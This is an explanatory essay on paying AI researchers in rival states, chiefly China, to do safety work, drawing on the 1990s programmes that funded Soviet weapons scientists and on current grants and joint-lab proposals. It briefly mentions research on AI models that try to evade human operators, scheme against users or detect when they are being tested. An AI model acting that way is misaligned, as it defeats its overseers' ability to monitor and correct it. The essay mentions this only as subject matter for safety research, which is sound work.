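# Funding AI Safety Research in Rival States to Draw Researchers Away from Capabilities Work

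## The proposal and the argument behind it

Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have suggested that charities or governments should pay scientists in a rival country to make AI safer, partly so that they spend less time making it more powerful. In the simplest version, a foreign foundation offers a laboratory in Beijing three years of pay for twenty researchers. The researchers keep their jobs there and, in return for the funding, study how AI systems fail and how people can keep control of them.

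Western governments and donors tried a similar idea after the Soviet Union collapsed, when they paid its weapons scientists to do civilian research. Some of the money went through a centre in Moscow that Hollon, in *From Russia, with Labs*, called a "risk manager" against the spread of weapons. For AI, nearly everyone has China in mind as the rival.

China trails the United States in AI by roughly six to nine months. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have lagged by seven months on average. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. The gap in computing power is much wider. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven to one in America's favour, and Parrack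 (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, at nine to one. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whereas in China dozens of companies, including a food-delivery firm, build competitive models.

### Capabilities, safety and redirection

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply. A famous example is "deep residual nets", a design that let engineers train neural networks with many more layers than before. Microsoft Research Asia, an American-funded laboratory in Beijing that Bill Gates set up in 1998, introduced the design in 2015. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as a case of foreign investment in China that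 moved the whole field forward.

Safety research is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. One example is designing a test that shows whether a model will try to evade its human operator. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) counts methods for such tests among the most valuable things the two countries could share.

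Both definitions classify work by its intended purpose, which may differ from its effects. A capability externality is a gain in what AI systems can do that comes as a side effect of safety research. The usual example, which Bucknall and colleagues also give, is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. This makes models both less likely to produce harmful text and better at the tasks people give them.

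Redirection means paying scientists with dangerous skills to work on something less dangerous. The standard example is a Soviet missile engineer paid a Western salary to do civilian research. The twenty researchers in Beijing would be the AI version if they had been building more capable models before the grant. Emigration differs from redirection because it removes scientists from the rival's workforce. Wang observes that many Chinese researchers go to the United States for higher pay and more computing power. A redirected scientist stays in the rival's workforce with the same skills and can return to the old work when the grant runs out.

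Two governments have a say in any such arrangement. The host government is that of the rival state where the funded researchers work, and the funding government is the one that pays for the research, or whose citizens do. The money could go to grants, visits between laboratories, or a joint safety institute, which is a body that does only safety research and that two or more states, including rivals, staff or pay for.

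### Three aims

Why would a foundation want to do this? People give at least three answers, and often give them together.

The funding is meant to have three effects. The first is diversion, meaning capabilities work that researchers don't do because they are paid to do something else. The second is additionality, a term from the study of aid and subsidies, meaning safety research that would not have happened without the funding. The third is contact, meaning knowledge of the other side's scientists and some degree of trust in them. Sheehan considers trust between the two superpowers unrealistic at present and also unnecessary, but he thinks regular talks can build confidence that the other side understands the technology and its risks.

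Suppose that of the twenty researchers funded by the Beijing grant, ten had planned to do safety research anyway, four worked on computer science outside AI, and six did capabilities research. The foundation pays for twenty safety researchers but adds only ten to the number there would have been. If the laboratory then hires four new people to carry on the work that the six have dropped, capabilities research in Beijing loses a net two people. Hiring someone to fill a departed researcher's place is called replacement, and it cancels some of the diversion.

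The same bookkeeping works for any programme. Let *N* be the number of researchers it funds, *s* the share who would have done safety research anyway, *c* the share who would have done capabilities research, and *r* the share of the vacated capabilities posts that employers fill. Then, counting heads only:

- additionality = *N* × (1 − *s*)
- diversion = *N* × *c* × (1 − *r*)

Since *s* and *c* cannot add up to more than one, diversion by this count can never exceed additionality. Everyone the grant draws out of capabilities research is a new safety researcher, and some new safety researchers come from elsewhere. Counting people is a crude measure, though, because a brilliant engineer may be a mediocre safety researcher, in which case the capabilities work lost could matter more than the safety work gained.

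The formulas also assume that the funded people do safety research, but applicants may instead relabel, describing work they had already planned as safety research to get the money. A laboratory that changes only its project titles gives the foundation neither diversion nor additionality. Funding honest applicants may also add little, because Chinese institutions already do some of this work. *China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, names Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory among those that publish safety research on frontier systems.

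A programme can therefore succeed at one aim and fail at the others. A fellowship that brings mathematics students into safety research adds to that research but takes nobody away from capabilities work. A grant that draws a company's best engineers into safety research for three years, but produces only useless papers, achieves diversion and little else. A yearly meeting of people who already study AI safety may produce excellent contact but no diversion. Such a meeting would be a small Track II dialogue, the diplomatic term for talks between experts from different countries who do not officially represent their governments. Some ordinary contact already exists without any special programme. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent partner of American researchers, though most American papers on AI safety still have no foreign co-author.

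The aim also determines whom to pay. To achieve diversion, a foundation would look for the engineers whose loss would most hurt a leading company, and would judge the grant by what they stopped doing. For additionality, it would fund whoever did the best safety work per dollar, quite possibly students. For contact, it might choose well-connected senior scientists and spend most of the money on travel. A commenter on *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, a 2022 post on the internet forum LessWrong, wrote that the design of a funding programme in general depends heavily on its goal.

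### Six premises

Someone who wants the whole scheme, with researchers leaving capabilities work and doing valuable safety work instead, has to believe six things.

1. **Money changes what researchers work on.** With the grant they do something that they would not have done without it.
2. **The change reduces capabilities work.** At least some of the researchers would otherwise have done capabilities research, and their employers do not fill every place they leave.
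3. **The safety work does not itself feed capabilities.** Any capability externality is small beside the gain in safety. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives an idea of what failure would look like: in a few cases, discoveries about the inner workings of neural networks have inspired designs that are more efficient and no safer.
4. **A safer rival lowers total risk.** An AI accident in one country can harm people in another, so each side gains when the other has fewer accidents. The premise says that this gain outweighs whatever the rival can do with systems that it now dares to use more widely.
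5. **The host government permits it.** Researchers can take the money, do the work and share the results without official obstruction or punishment.
6. **The funding government permits it.** The law allows the payments and the exchange of knowledge that comes with them, and officials do not stop them.

These are matters of degree. Employers may replace half of those who leave, and a government may allow a conference but forbid a grant.

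Diversion needs the first three premises and both permissions. If nobody changes work, or if employers replace everyone who does, capabilities research goes on as before. If the new safety results make models more capable, the rival regains the progress it lost. Diversion does not need premise 4, because its benefit would come from slowing the rival, which might be no safer than before. A funder with this aim would instead have to defend the assumption that slowing the rival makes the world less dangerous.

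The additionality argument does not need premise 2. The amount of safety research is the same whether the researchers came from capabilities work or from graduate school, and whether or not anyone replaced them in their old jobs. The argument still needs the other premises, some of them in a weaker form. The safety work may advance capabilities a little, provided the safety gain is worth it. As a rough example, Sheehan suggests that Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Premise 4 matters to the extent that the benefit comes from making the rival's own systems safer. If the researchers publish their results and American companies also use them, that part of the benefit does not depend on premise 4.

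The benefit of contact between scientists depends on the fewest assumptions. It doesn't require anyone to leave capabilities work, and it doesn't depend on premise 1, since the most useful people to know may be those who were already doing safety research. It does require both governments to let the scientists meet. Premise 3 also calls for some care, because scientists who discuss their work can pass on knowledge that helps with capabilities.

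Diversion requires all six premises to be true. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an 80 percent chance of being true and that the chances are independent. All six would then hold about 26 percent of the time, and the two permissions alone 64 percent of the time. The real chances are surely neither equal nor independent (a government hostile to the grant will probably also be hostile to the researchers' publishing), but a foundation that aims to divert researchers is less likely to succeed than one that wants to get to know some scientists.

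### Which aims people have proposed

Most published proposals aim to produce safety research that would not otherwise happen or to build contact between rival states. Bucknall and colleagues give four reasons why rival states cooperate on strategic technology: to manage risks that neither can manage alone, to share a technology when sharing serves the leading state's interest, to reduce uncertainty about each other, and to pool money and expertise. None of the four is to keep the other side's scientists away from dangerous work. Sheehan names two objectives for engagement with China, safer systems in both countries and more awareness of each other's safety practices. He wants both countries to build AI more safely while they continue to compete.

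The clearest call for additionality is a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. It calls on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit research in at least the same proportion. If a company's budget were fixed, this would also leave less money for capabilities research. But the scientists justify the spending on the grounds that safety needs immense research progress.

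Even some who want China to fall further behind in AI support contact with its safety experts. In May 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argued for tighter controls on Chinese laboratories' access to computing power and for a commanding American lead by 2028. The same document supported talks with Chinese experts on safety and said a large lead would help those talks. 80,000 Hours suggests safety jobs at Chinese AI companies as a possible career, but warns that whoever takes one might speed up the technology, which would be close to the opposite of diverting researchers from capabilities work.

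The diversion aim comes mainly from the Soviet analogy and from internet forum posts, which are mostly about AI researchers in general and treat China as an afterthought. *Convincing All Capability Researchers* proposes to pay the thousand most respected AI researchers a million dollars each for three months of work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, with another hundred million dollars for a solution that specialists cannot refute. The author expects them to fail and, having tried, to be more willing to tell colleagues that the problem is real and hard. The immediate purpose is therefore persuasion, and any diversion would come later, from researchers who had changed their minds. One commenter described "wild success" as the movement of significant resources from capabilities research to less dangerous things. The author had no plan for China and asked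 for help, calling the task of convincing the Communist Party and the researchers it backs "a blank spot in my map".

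## What paying Soviet scientists achieved

The Soviet Union had several hundred institutes that researched, developed and built nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. When the country broke up at the end of 1991, between 30,000 and 75,000 senior scientists worked in them, and the new Russian government could not afford to keep them busy. In a 2004 lecture, which the Wilson Center summarized in *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Deborah Yarsike Ball of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said state funding for science fell 75 percent between 1991 and 1994. Gerber and Ball report in *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (2008) that by 1999 Russia had about half as many researchers as in Soviet times.

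Western governments feared that weapons scientists who could no longer feed their families would sell their knowledge to Iran, Iraq, North Korea or terrorists. Some scientists did look for buyers. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how Igor Domaradskij, a former director at the biological weapons institute in Obolensk, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992.

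### The Moscow centre

In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. It began funding research in 1994, and a smaller centre in Kyiv followed a year later. The most detailed account of how they worked is *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. By March 2001 donors had put $283.2 million into projects through the Moscow centre. The United States had paid about 45 percent of this, the European Union 35 percent, Japan 13 percent, and other countries and private companies the rest.

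To start a project, a team of scientists wrote a proposal, perhaps for a cancer drug or a method of cleaning up pollution, and sent it through their institute to their own government. The government could refuse. If it agreed, it also certified that the team's senior members had weapons expertise, which the Americans could not independently check. The centre then forwarded the proposal to the donors, and each donor decided separately whether to fund it.

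About a thousand proposals a year went through three reviews in Washington. Officials from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy first looked for conflicts with American policy, such as an institute's dealings with Iranian weapons researchers. Scientists from the national laboratories and elsewhere then judged the research, and the reviewers recommended against any team in which fewer than half the members were former senior weapons scientists. Finally, security officials asked whether the work could help anyone build a weapon. They turned down a proposal for a rocket that would launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. For a board meeting in March 2001, the State Department considered 148 proposals for the Moscow centre, found 92 acceptable and funded 31.

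The centre paid scientists directly into their personal bank accounts after its staff checked the project's quarterly financial reports. An institute received no more than 10 percent of a project's cost for overheads such as heat and electricity. Senior scientists earned $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day. Projects also paid for computers, laboratory supplies and trips to conferences abroad, and each American-funded project had a Western collaborator.

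Gerber and Ball report that by December 2007 the Moscow centre had spent $785.2 million on 2,578 projects with 69,218 participants. That is about $11,300 per person over fourteen years, including equipment and overheads. Some participants were junior scientists and technicians, who had never been the main worry.

### Part-time grants and weapons work

Few of these people changed jobs. GAO found that 6,544 senior scientists worked on American-funded projects at the two centres in 2000. Nearly half of them, 3,156, spent fifty days or fewer on the projects that year, and another 1,773 spent between 51 and 100 days. Only 207 worked close to full time, which the centres defined as 220 days. If each scientist worked the midpoint of their band, the 6,544 did about as much work as 2,100 full-time people. The formula for diversion in the previous section counts people, so it would have overstated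 the effect about threefold here, even if every scientist had come straight from a weapons project.

The pay was high enough to make part-time work worthwhile. A scientist who worked a hundred days at $20 a day earned $2,000, as much as the average Russian worker earned in five hundred days. The scientist could live on that for a year while remaining on the staff of a weapons institute.

The donors did not know what the scientists did with the rest of their time. Their inspectors could see only the work on the project, and they had to give an institute 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit. The contracts did not forbid scientists from continuing their institute's other research, which in Russia could include nuclear weapons. GAO's auditors examined 35 projects at nine institutes and found that the centres followed their own monitoring rules. The most serious offence the Kyiv centre reported was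 a scientist charging for days he spent in hospital. The donors could therefore be fairly confident that they were getting the civilian research they paid for, but they could not tell whether Russia was doing any less weapons research.

Two US Energy Department programmes provide better evidence on this. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) reports that, according to Russian officials, most of the scientists paid by the Nuclear Cities Initiative, a scheme to create civilian jobs in closed nuclear towns, still worked on weapons of mass destruction and also drew a state salary. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) found that some grantees of the older Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention were still doing weapons work. Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008) reports that about 15 percent of the grantees checked in a later audit of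 that programme were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons.

When the US National Academies reviewed the Moscow centre in 1996, the centre's officials said that they wanted to offer weapons scientists other work, so that fewer would be tempted to sell their expertise. They said they had never aimed to stop all of these scientists from doing weapons research in their own countries, and they did not regard its continuation as a failure. The reviewers found no evidence that the centre's money supported military research.

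The AI proposal, at least in its diversion form, has a different aim. Donors in the 1990s accepted that Russia would go on employing nuclear weapons designers, but worried that one of them might take a job in Tehran. As the National Academies observed, one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave American atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, could do real damage without emigrating. The danger was what the scientists already knew, whereas someone who wants to slow Chinese AI is worried about researchers' future work and wants them to do less of it for China's own programme. A grant for a hundred days a year may be enough to keep a physicist from selling secrets, but an AI engineer with the same grant could still spend most of the year on capabilities research.

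The money may also have helped weapons institutes survive. According to GAO, American officials weighed this risk when they reviewed proposals, since a project could keep open an institute that would otherwise have cut its research. One critic told Lincoln Daily News (2011) that supporting these institutes had probably undone any good the programme did. Adriaan van der Meer, who directed the Moscow centre, credited it with creating a civilian research community almost from scratch. Both may be right, because the same institutes often did both weapons and civilian research.

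### Willingness to work for rogue states

It is hard to establish whether the grants kept scientists from selling their skills, because nobody can count sales that did not happen. GAO officials told Congress later in 2001, in testimony also titled *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, that Russia restricted access to its sites and that the effect of aid on a scientist's motives was inherently difficult to assess. The White House had a similar difficulty when it graded the State Department's programme in 2004. Its *Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise Assessment* gave the programme 100 percent for purpose and design and 60 percent for results.

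Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, used a survey to study scientists' motives. The State Department paid for the survey to evaluate the Moscow centre. Between November 2002 and January 2003, a Russian polling firm interviewed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success, and 38 percent had never applied.

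About one in five scientists said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The figure was 12 percent among those with a Western grant and 25 percent among those without one. Ball concluded in her lecture that "the programs work."

The difference is large, but the money may not have caused it. Donors choose whom to fund, and a scientist good enough to win a Western grant probably had better prospects than a job in Iran anyway. Ball and Gerber's conference paper, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports that Russian grants did not reduce the surveyed scientists' willingness to work in these countries. This result counts against the idea that donors' choices explain the difference, because Russian foundations presumably also favoured the better applicants. Perhaps Western grants did something that Russian grants could not, such as giving scientists colleagues abroad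 whom they did not want to lose, but the scientists who won them may already have had such colleagues.

The sample was also limited, because the Ministry of Atomic Energy would not let the interviewers into its institutes. The 602 scientists therefore came from "open" establishments that did civilian research and, in some cases, military research. In 2004 Gerber and Ball reached 600 scientists in eleven closed biological institutes, but only on condition that the institutes' own employees carried out the interviews. Gerber and Ball left those answers out of their 2008 analysis.

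The interviewers also had to replace 130 scientists drawn for the main survey who were working abroad or in some distant place. If any of them had gone to Iran, the survey would have missed the people it was about. Participants knew the survey was meant to evaluate Western programmes, so anyone hoping for another grant had a reason to sound reliable.

Above all, the scientists were describing what they might do. Someone who would "consider" a post in Syria may never apply for one, and scientists already selling secrets are unlikely to tell a pollster. The survey is reasonable evidence that scientists with Western grants were less interested in such work, but it can't show how many the grants kept from going.

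In Ball and Gerber's survey, 61 percent of respondents agreed that Western grants and contracts had encouraged Russian scientists to do more work with non-military applications. This is the closest evidence of redirection, but it is an opinion about Russian scientists in general. Ball and Gerber did not measure how much time anyone had moved from weapons to civilian research.

### Soros's five hundred dollars

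In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million over two years to keep basic science in the former Soviet Union alive. His International Science Foundation started with emergency grants and needed a rule it could apply quickly. Scientists qualified if they had published at least three papers in listed journals since 1988, had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992, and had not worked abroad for more than three months that year. They also had to promise to spend most of 1993 on their research. Every eligible applicant received $500, about a year's salary. The money went out within four months of the announcement, and nobody checked afterwards what the recipients did.

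More than 28,000 scientists received the grant, about $14 million in total. The foundation gave another $1,000 to each of about 2,000 leading scientists to share with their research teams. It chose them by how often other researchers cited the journals they published in. Scientists later competed for larger grants. Gerber and Ball credit such foreign programmes with introducing competitive grants to Russia, where the Soviet state had funded whole institutes with lump sums.

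In *Saving Soviet Science*, the economist Ganguli (2017) measured the effects of the emergency grants by comparing scientists who had just met the three-paper requirement with others who had just missed it. The working paper of the same name (Ganguli, 2011) explains the method with two imaginary Moscow physicists of similar age. Each published two papers in 1992, but one had published an earlier paper in 1988 and the other in 1987. The two are similar scientists, but only the first was eligible for the $500.

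In practice the line was blurred. Many scientists who qualified never applied, and errors in matching names meant that some who appeared not to qualify had received a grant. About 26 percent of those just above the line had the money, compared with 11 percent of those just below. Ganguli therefore scaled up the difference in what the two groups did later:

effect of a grant = jump in later publications at the cutoff ÷ jump in the share of scientists with a grant at the cutoff

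On her graphs, the number of papers published from 1994 to 1997 rises by about 0.4 at the cutoff, and the share of scientists with a grant rises by about 0.15. Dividing the first by the second gives between two and three extra papers per grant. Her full estimate, which accounts for career length, is 1.9 extra papers, compared with an average of 1.7 published by scientists just below the cutoff. From 1994 to 2002, the grant added 4.8 papers to an average of 3.5, so Soros paid about $100 for each additional paper.

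The grants also kept people in science, at least by Ganguli's definition of publishing at least one paper during the period. She found no clear effect for 1994 to 1997. For 1998 to 2002, the grant raised the share still publishing by about 41 percentage points, from a base of 50 percent. The standard error is 17 points, so the true effect could be much smaller.

This is strong evidence for the first premise of the AI proposal, that money changes what researchers work on, but weak evidence for the second, that it draws them away from dangerous work. A scientist who publishes open research may also be designing warheads. Most of the scientists Ganguli studied probably had no weapons work to give up, since they were basic researchers, mainly in the Academy of Sciences and similar institutions. She measured how much research the Soros grants added, but nobody has measured whether they drew scientists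 away from weapons work.

Her estimates also apply to scientists near the cutoff, who had published only two or three papers in six years. The evidence on the stars comes from the team grants. Ganguli matched each team leader who received one with a similar scientist who did not, and found that the grant raised the leader's output by about 8 percent and the likelihood of emigrating by 5.7 percentage points. She suspects the money kept these scientists productive long enough to receive offers from abroad. The added emigration would have disappointed a foundation that wanted to keep talent in Russia, though some advocates of slowing a rival might count it as a success.

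The grant's effect depended on where the scientists lived. Outside Moscow, the $500 grant raised the share still publishing in 1994–1997 by 38 percentage points. In Moscow, it had no detectable effect on who stayed in science, in those years or later. Moscow scientists could find better-paid jobs outside research and had a better chance of getting money from another donor. Among those in Moscow who kept publishing, the grant reduced emigration by 32 percentage points, perhaps because $500 let them support themselves without leaving.

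Ganguli says the grants worked so well because funding was scarce. Studies of research grants elsewhere have tended to find negligible effects, and a scientist in a rich country who misses one grant can usually find another. After 1991, the former Soviet Union had a great many trained scientists and hardly any money to employ them.

### Russia in the 1990s and China in 2026

That scarcity was one of several conditions that made Soviet scientists easy to hire. Chinese AI researchers work under very different ones.

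Russian scientists' salaries had collapsed by the mid-1990s. When the National Academies visited Russian institutes in that period, they were repeatedly told that a mid-level researcher earned about $100 a month. A foreign donor could therefore double a researcher's income for another $100 a month. China has had no such collapse, and AI researchers at its leading companies are in no danger of poverty.

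Suppose, for illustration, that the engineers a foundation wants earn $150,000 a year. Soros paid 28,000 scientists a year's salary for $14 million, but paying that many of these engineers for a year would cost $4.2 billion. A large foundation could afford the $9 million needed to pay the twenty researchers in the Beijing example for three years, but that is only twenty people. Students and badly funded academics would be cheaper, and the Soviet results apply more easily to them, but few of them would otherwise be building the most capable models.

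Russia's science budget fell roughly tenfold between 1991 and 1999, according to *Science in the New Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, and institutes were left with staff they could neither use nor pay. A director who let them work for foreigners lost little and gained the overhead payment. Chinese AI laboratories, by contrast, have plenty for their staff to do, so a manager who gave up a good engineer for three years would lose work the laboratory needs.

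Chinese laboratories do lack computing power, so time on a large foreign computer might tempt a Chinese researcher much as dollars tempted a Russian one. But a researcher can use computing time to train a more powerful model in a way that a Russian scientist could not use dollars to build a missile. A funder would have to control what the researchers ran on the machines, and the Moscow centre's inspectors never had that kind of control over how grantees spent their working year.

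**The host government agreed.** Russia helped to found the Moscow centre, had a seat on its board and could veto any project in its territory. It had good reasons to consent, since it could not pay the scientists itself, did not want them in Iran either, and was allowed by the donors to continue its own weapons programme. But its consent had limits. According to GAO, four biological weapons institutes under the Ministry of Defence never submitted a proposal. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* reported that Russia later moved to withdraw from the centre. A foundation that openly tried to draw researchers away from capabilities work would be asking China for a larger concession than anyone asked of Russia, because China would have to let foreigners slow down an industry it is trying to build up.

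**Few competing employers.** Hardly anyone in Russia in the 1990s was hiring nuclear weapons designers, and working for the foreign governments the donors feared meant moving to Iran or North Korea. The Moscow centre could therefore attract people with $20 a day. An AI engineer in Beijing can choose among dozens of Chinese companies, or go to America for higher pay. The closest Soviet parallel is probably the scientists in Moscow, who could turn to other jobs and other donors. Ganguli found no detectable effect of a year's salary on whether they stayed in science.

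## Grants, joint institutes and exchanges: what is proposed and what exists

AI has no equivalent of the Moscow centre. A Chinese researcher who wants foreign money for safety work can apply to a few international grant programmes, and scientists from China and the West meet regularly. Academics have also drawn up plans for international AI laboratories. Nearly all of these efforts aim to support safety research that would not otherwise happen or to bring researchers into contact. A few writers have proposed paying researchers to leave capabilities work, but none of these programmes does so.

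### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. It began with £15 million, a large sum for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of AI safety, had put about $12 million into technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The other backers include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, several charities, and public bodies in Canada and Australia.

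Researchers in China were formally eligible to apply. The Institute's *How to apply* page invited teams from universities, start-ups and non-profits "worldwide", and its *Clarification Questions* (2025) confirmed that applicants could have any nationality. A university qualified if its own country's main research agency could fund it, and Tsinghua or Peking University would easily meet that condition. Applicants also had to pass checks on their finances, legal registration and risk of fraud, and the Institute reserved the right to carry out more.

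The Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its announcement *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The winners came from eight countries, which the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* did not name. Funders and grantees have described some of the awards individually, including work in the United States, Canada and Germany, but too few to establish whether any of the 60 teams works in China.

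The researchers chose their own topics within a list of priorities. Staff at the Institute spent several weeks helping shortlisted teams improve their proposals, and a separate panel then assessed the proposals. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each backer could also score proposals by its own criteria. An application from Beijing would therefore have needed a backer willing to pay for it, and the backers include Western governments and companies that compete with Chinese laboratories.

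Successful applicants stay with their current employer, which the fund pays monthly in arrears. The grant ends if the lead researcher moves to another university. The Moscow centre, by contrast, paid scientists directly. The British method is normal for universities and works well enough if the aim is to add research that wouldn't otherwise happen. It is less suited to drawing researchers away from capabilities work, because the grant covers all eligible costs, including salaries. A company that assigns an engineer to a funded project therefore no longer has to pay that engineer and can spend the savings on a replacement.

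The grantee owns the results but gives the Project a licence to use them anywhere without charge and to let others do the same. A foundation that funded Chinese researchers could copy this rule, since it would let American or European developers use the work even if no Chinese company did.

Grants run from £50,000 to £1 million, usually for between six months and two years. At $1.3 to the pound, the largest would pay about nine of the $150,000 engineers in the earlier example for one year, with nothing left for computing power or overheads. But these grants can pay for full-time work, whereas most of the Moscow centre's grants covered only part of a scientist's year. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026), a German research institute, won one that pays five researchers to work full time for two years on whether AI models can detect when someone is testing them.

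The Project aims to fund safety research that would not otherwise be done. The Institute said it wanted researchers from many fields, including people who had never considered the subject. Its grantees include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. CIFAR (2026), a Canadian research funder that backs the Project, lists a University of Toronto project that uses simulated data from high-energy physics to study how models learn. These grants may well have produced additional safety research, but they are unlikely to have drawn any engineers away from AI companies.

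The application process also had no way to measure whether grants diverted researchers from capabilities work. Assessors judged whether the proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. Applicants had to explain why they needed the money, but not what they would have worked on without it. A foundation that wanted to slow a rival would have to ask that question and decide how much to trust the answer.

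One of the projects also shows how hard it is to separate safety research from capabilities work. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and a colleague are studying a training method that could make it easier to predict what kind of model results. They will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, the safety grant will also have funded an advance in capabilities.

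The British government promised a second round of grants for the summer of 2026. The Institute later said on its website for *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. This uncertainty matters more to an engineer considering leaving a company than to a professor with a permanent job. Few people would give up a career in capabilities research for a one-year grant from a fund that might not exist the year after.

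### Charitable money

It is unclear how much Western charities pay researchers inside China. Some of their money funds contact between the two sides. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, recommended two grants totalling $1,167,513 for the Safe AI Forum, according to its grant page *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses*. The Forum organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. The same sum would pay the twenty engineers in the Beijing example for less than five months, so a charity with a limited budget might prefer to fund meetings rather than salaries.

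Companies also give grants. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, runs an AI Safety Fund that awarded more than $5 million to 11 grantees in one round, an average of roughly half a million dollars each. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists among the grantees Apollo Research, for work on detecting AI agents that scheme against their users, and the California Institute of Technology, for work on detecting dangerous proteins. Grants of this size can support an academic group or a small non-profit, but a few of them would not change the staffing of a large Chinese company.

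### Plans for a joint laboratory

A joint laboratory would be far more ambitious than a grant programme. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the American and Chinese governments merge one of the best AI companies from each country, for example combining OpenAI and DeepSeek into "OpenSeek".

Goldstein and Salib begin with the danger of a race. If each government believes that the first to build very powerful AI will dominate the other, the one that falls behind has a reason to attack before it is too late, and both have a reason to neglect safety. The superpowers could agree to build fewer nuclear weapons, but Goldstein and Salib think a similar agreement would fail for AI, because the models with military uses will also cure diseases and make countries rich, and no government will give that up.

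An AI model is computer code, and copying it costs almost nothing. The country that is ahead could share its model with the other, and then neither would have an advantage. The obstacle is trust, since a government might share an inferior model and keep a better one secret. To solve this, Goldstein and Salib propose making the joint laboratory the best in the world. Both governments would direct their AI investments to it, and it would recruit the leading researchers of both countries with the highest pay and the most computing power. It would train one model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the computing power used to run the models roughly equally.

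That last condition would require the United States to give up much of its computing power of this kind. Dan Wang puts the American advantage in computing power in general at seven to one. If the same ratio holds here, an equal division would reduce the American share from seven units in every eight to four, a loss of about 43 percent. It is hard to imagine an American president agreeing to this while ahead.

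The plan does not fully solve the problem of trust either. The joint laboratory stays the best only if neither government secretly funds a better one. Each side must therefore trust the other's promise not to, which is much the same promise the laboratory was supposed to make unnecessary. A merged company would at least make cheating harder, because a government would have to staff its secret laboratory without many of its best people.

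OpenSeek would mainly do capabilities research, bringing together the most gifted engineers in both countries to build the most powerful models they could. Goldstein and Salib expect it to monitor its models for danger more responsibly than competing companies would, but it would not be a joint safety institute. For someone who wants to draw Chinese researchers away from capabilities work, it is a competing proposal. It would provide plenty of contact between researchers, and perhaps some additional safety research, but would abandon the goal of diverting them from capabilities work.

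An earlier American plan has the opposite problem, because it leaves China out. In March 2021 a commission that advised the US government on AI and national security recommended a multilateral AI research institute. The following year, Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues worked out the details at Stanford University in *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*. They wanted the United States to found the institute with "like-minded allies and partners", partly to show that technology built on democratic values could compete with the kind that authoritarian governments use for surveillance. The institute would study AI in general, including its risks and governance.

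Their plan is still useful because it answers practical questions that Goldstein and Salib leave open. The institute would occupy a building at an American university, which would save years of construction and hiring. The US government would pay to set it up, and the other members would share the later costs. The National Science Foundation would be the American agency in charge, using a cooperative agreement that gives it a more active role than an ordinary grant does. It already funds national AI institutes this way, at up to $4 million a year each for five years. Before any research began, the member governments would negotiate a founding agreement on the research agenda, security, data sharing and the ownership of inventions.

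The institute would also invite researchers for short stays, so that those whose employers could not spare them for long could still take part. Such visits are good for building contact between researchers but take them away from their usual jobs only briefly.

If some governments used this design for a joint safety institute with China as a member, the founding agreement would have to confine the work to safety, and somebody would have to enforce that. Chinese engineers who spent three years at an institute in, say, Singapore could not easily work for their old employer on the side, as the Moscow centre's scientists could. This would make diversion from capabilities work more reliable, but it would also make the loss of staff more obvious to the Chinese government, whose permission the institute would need.

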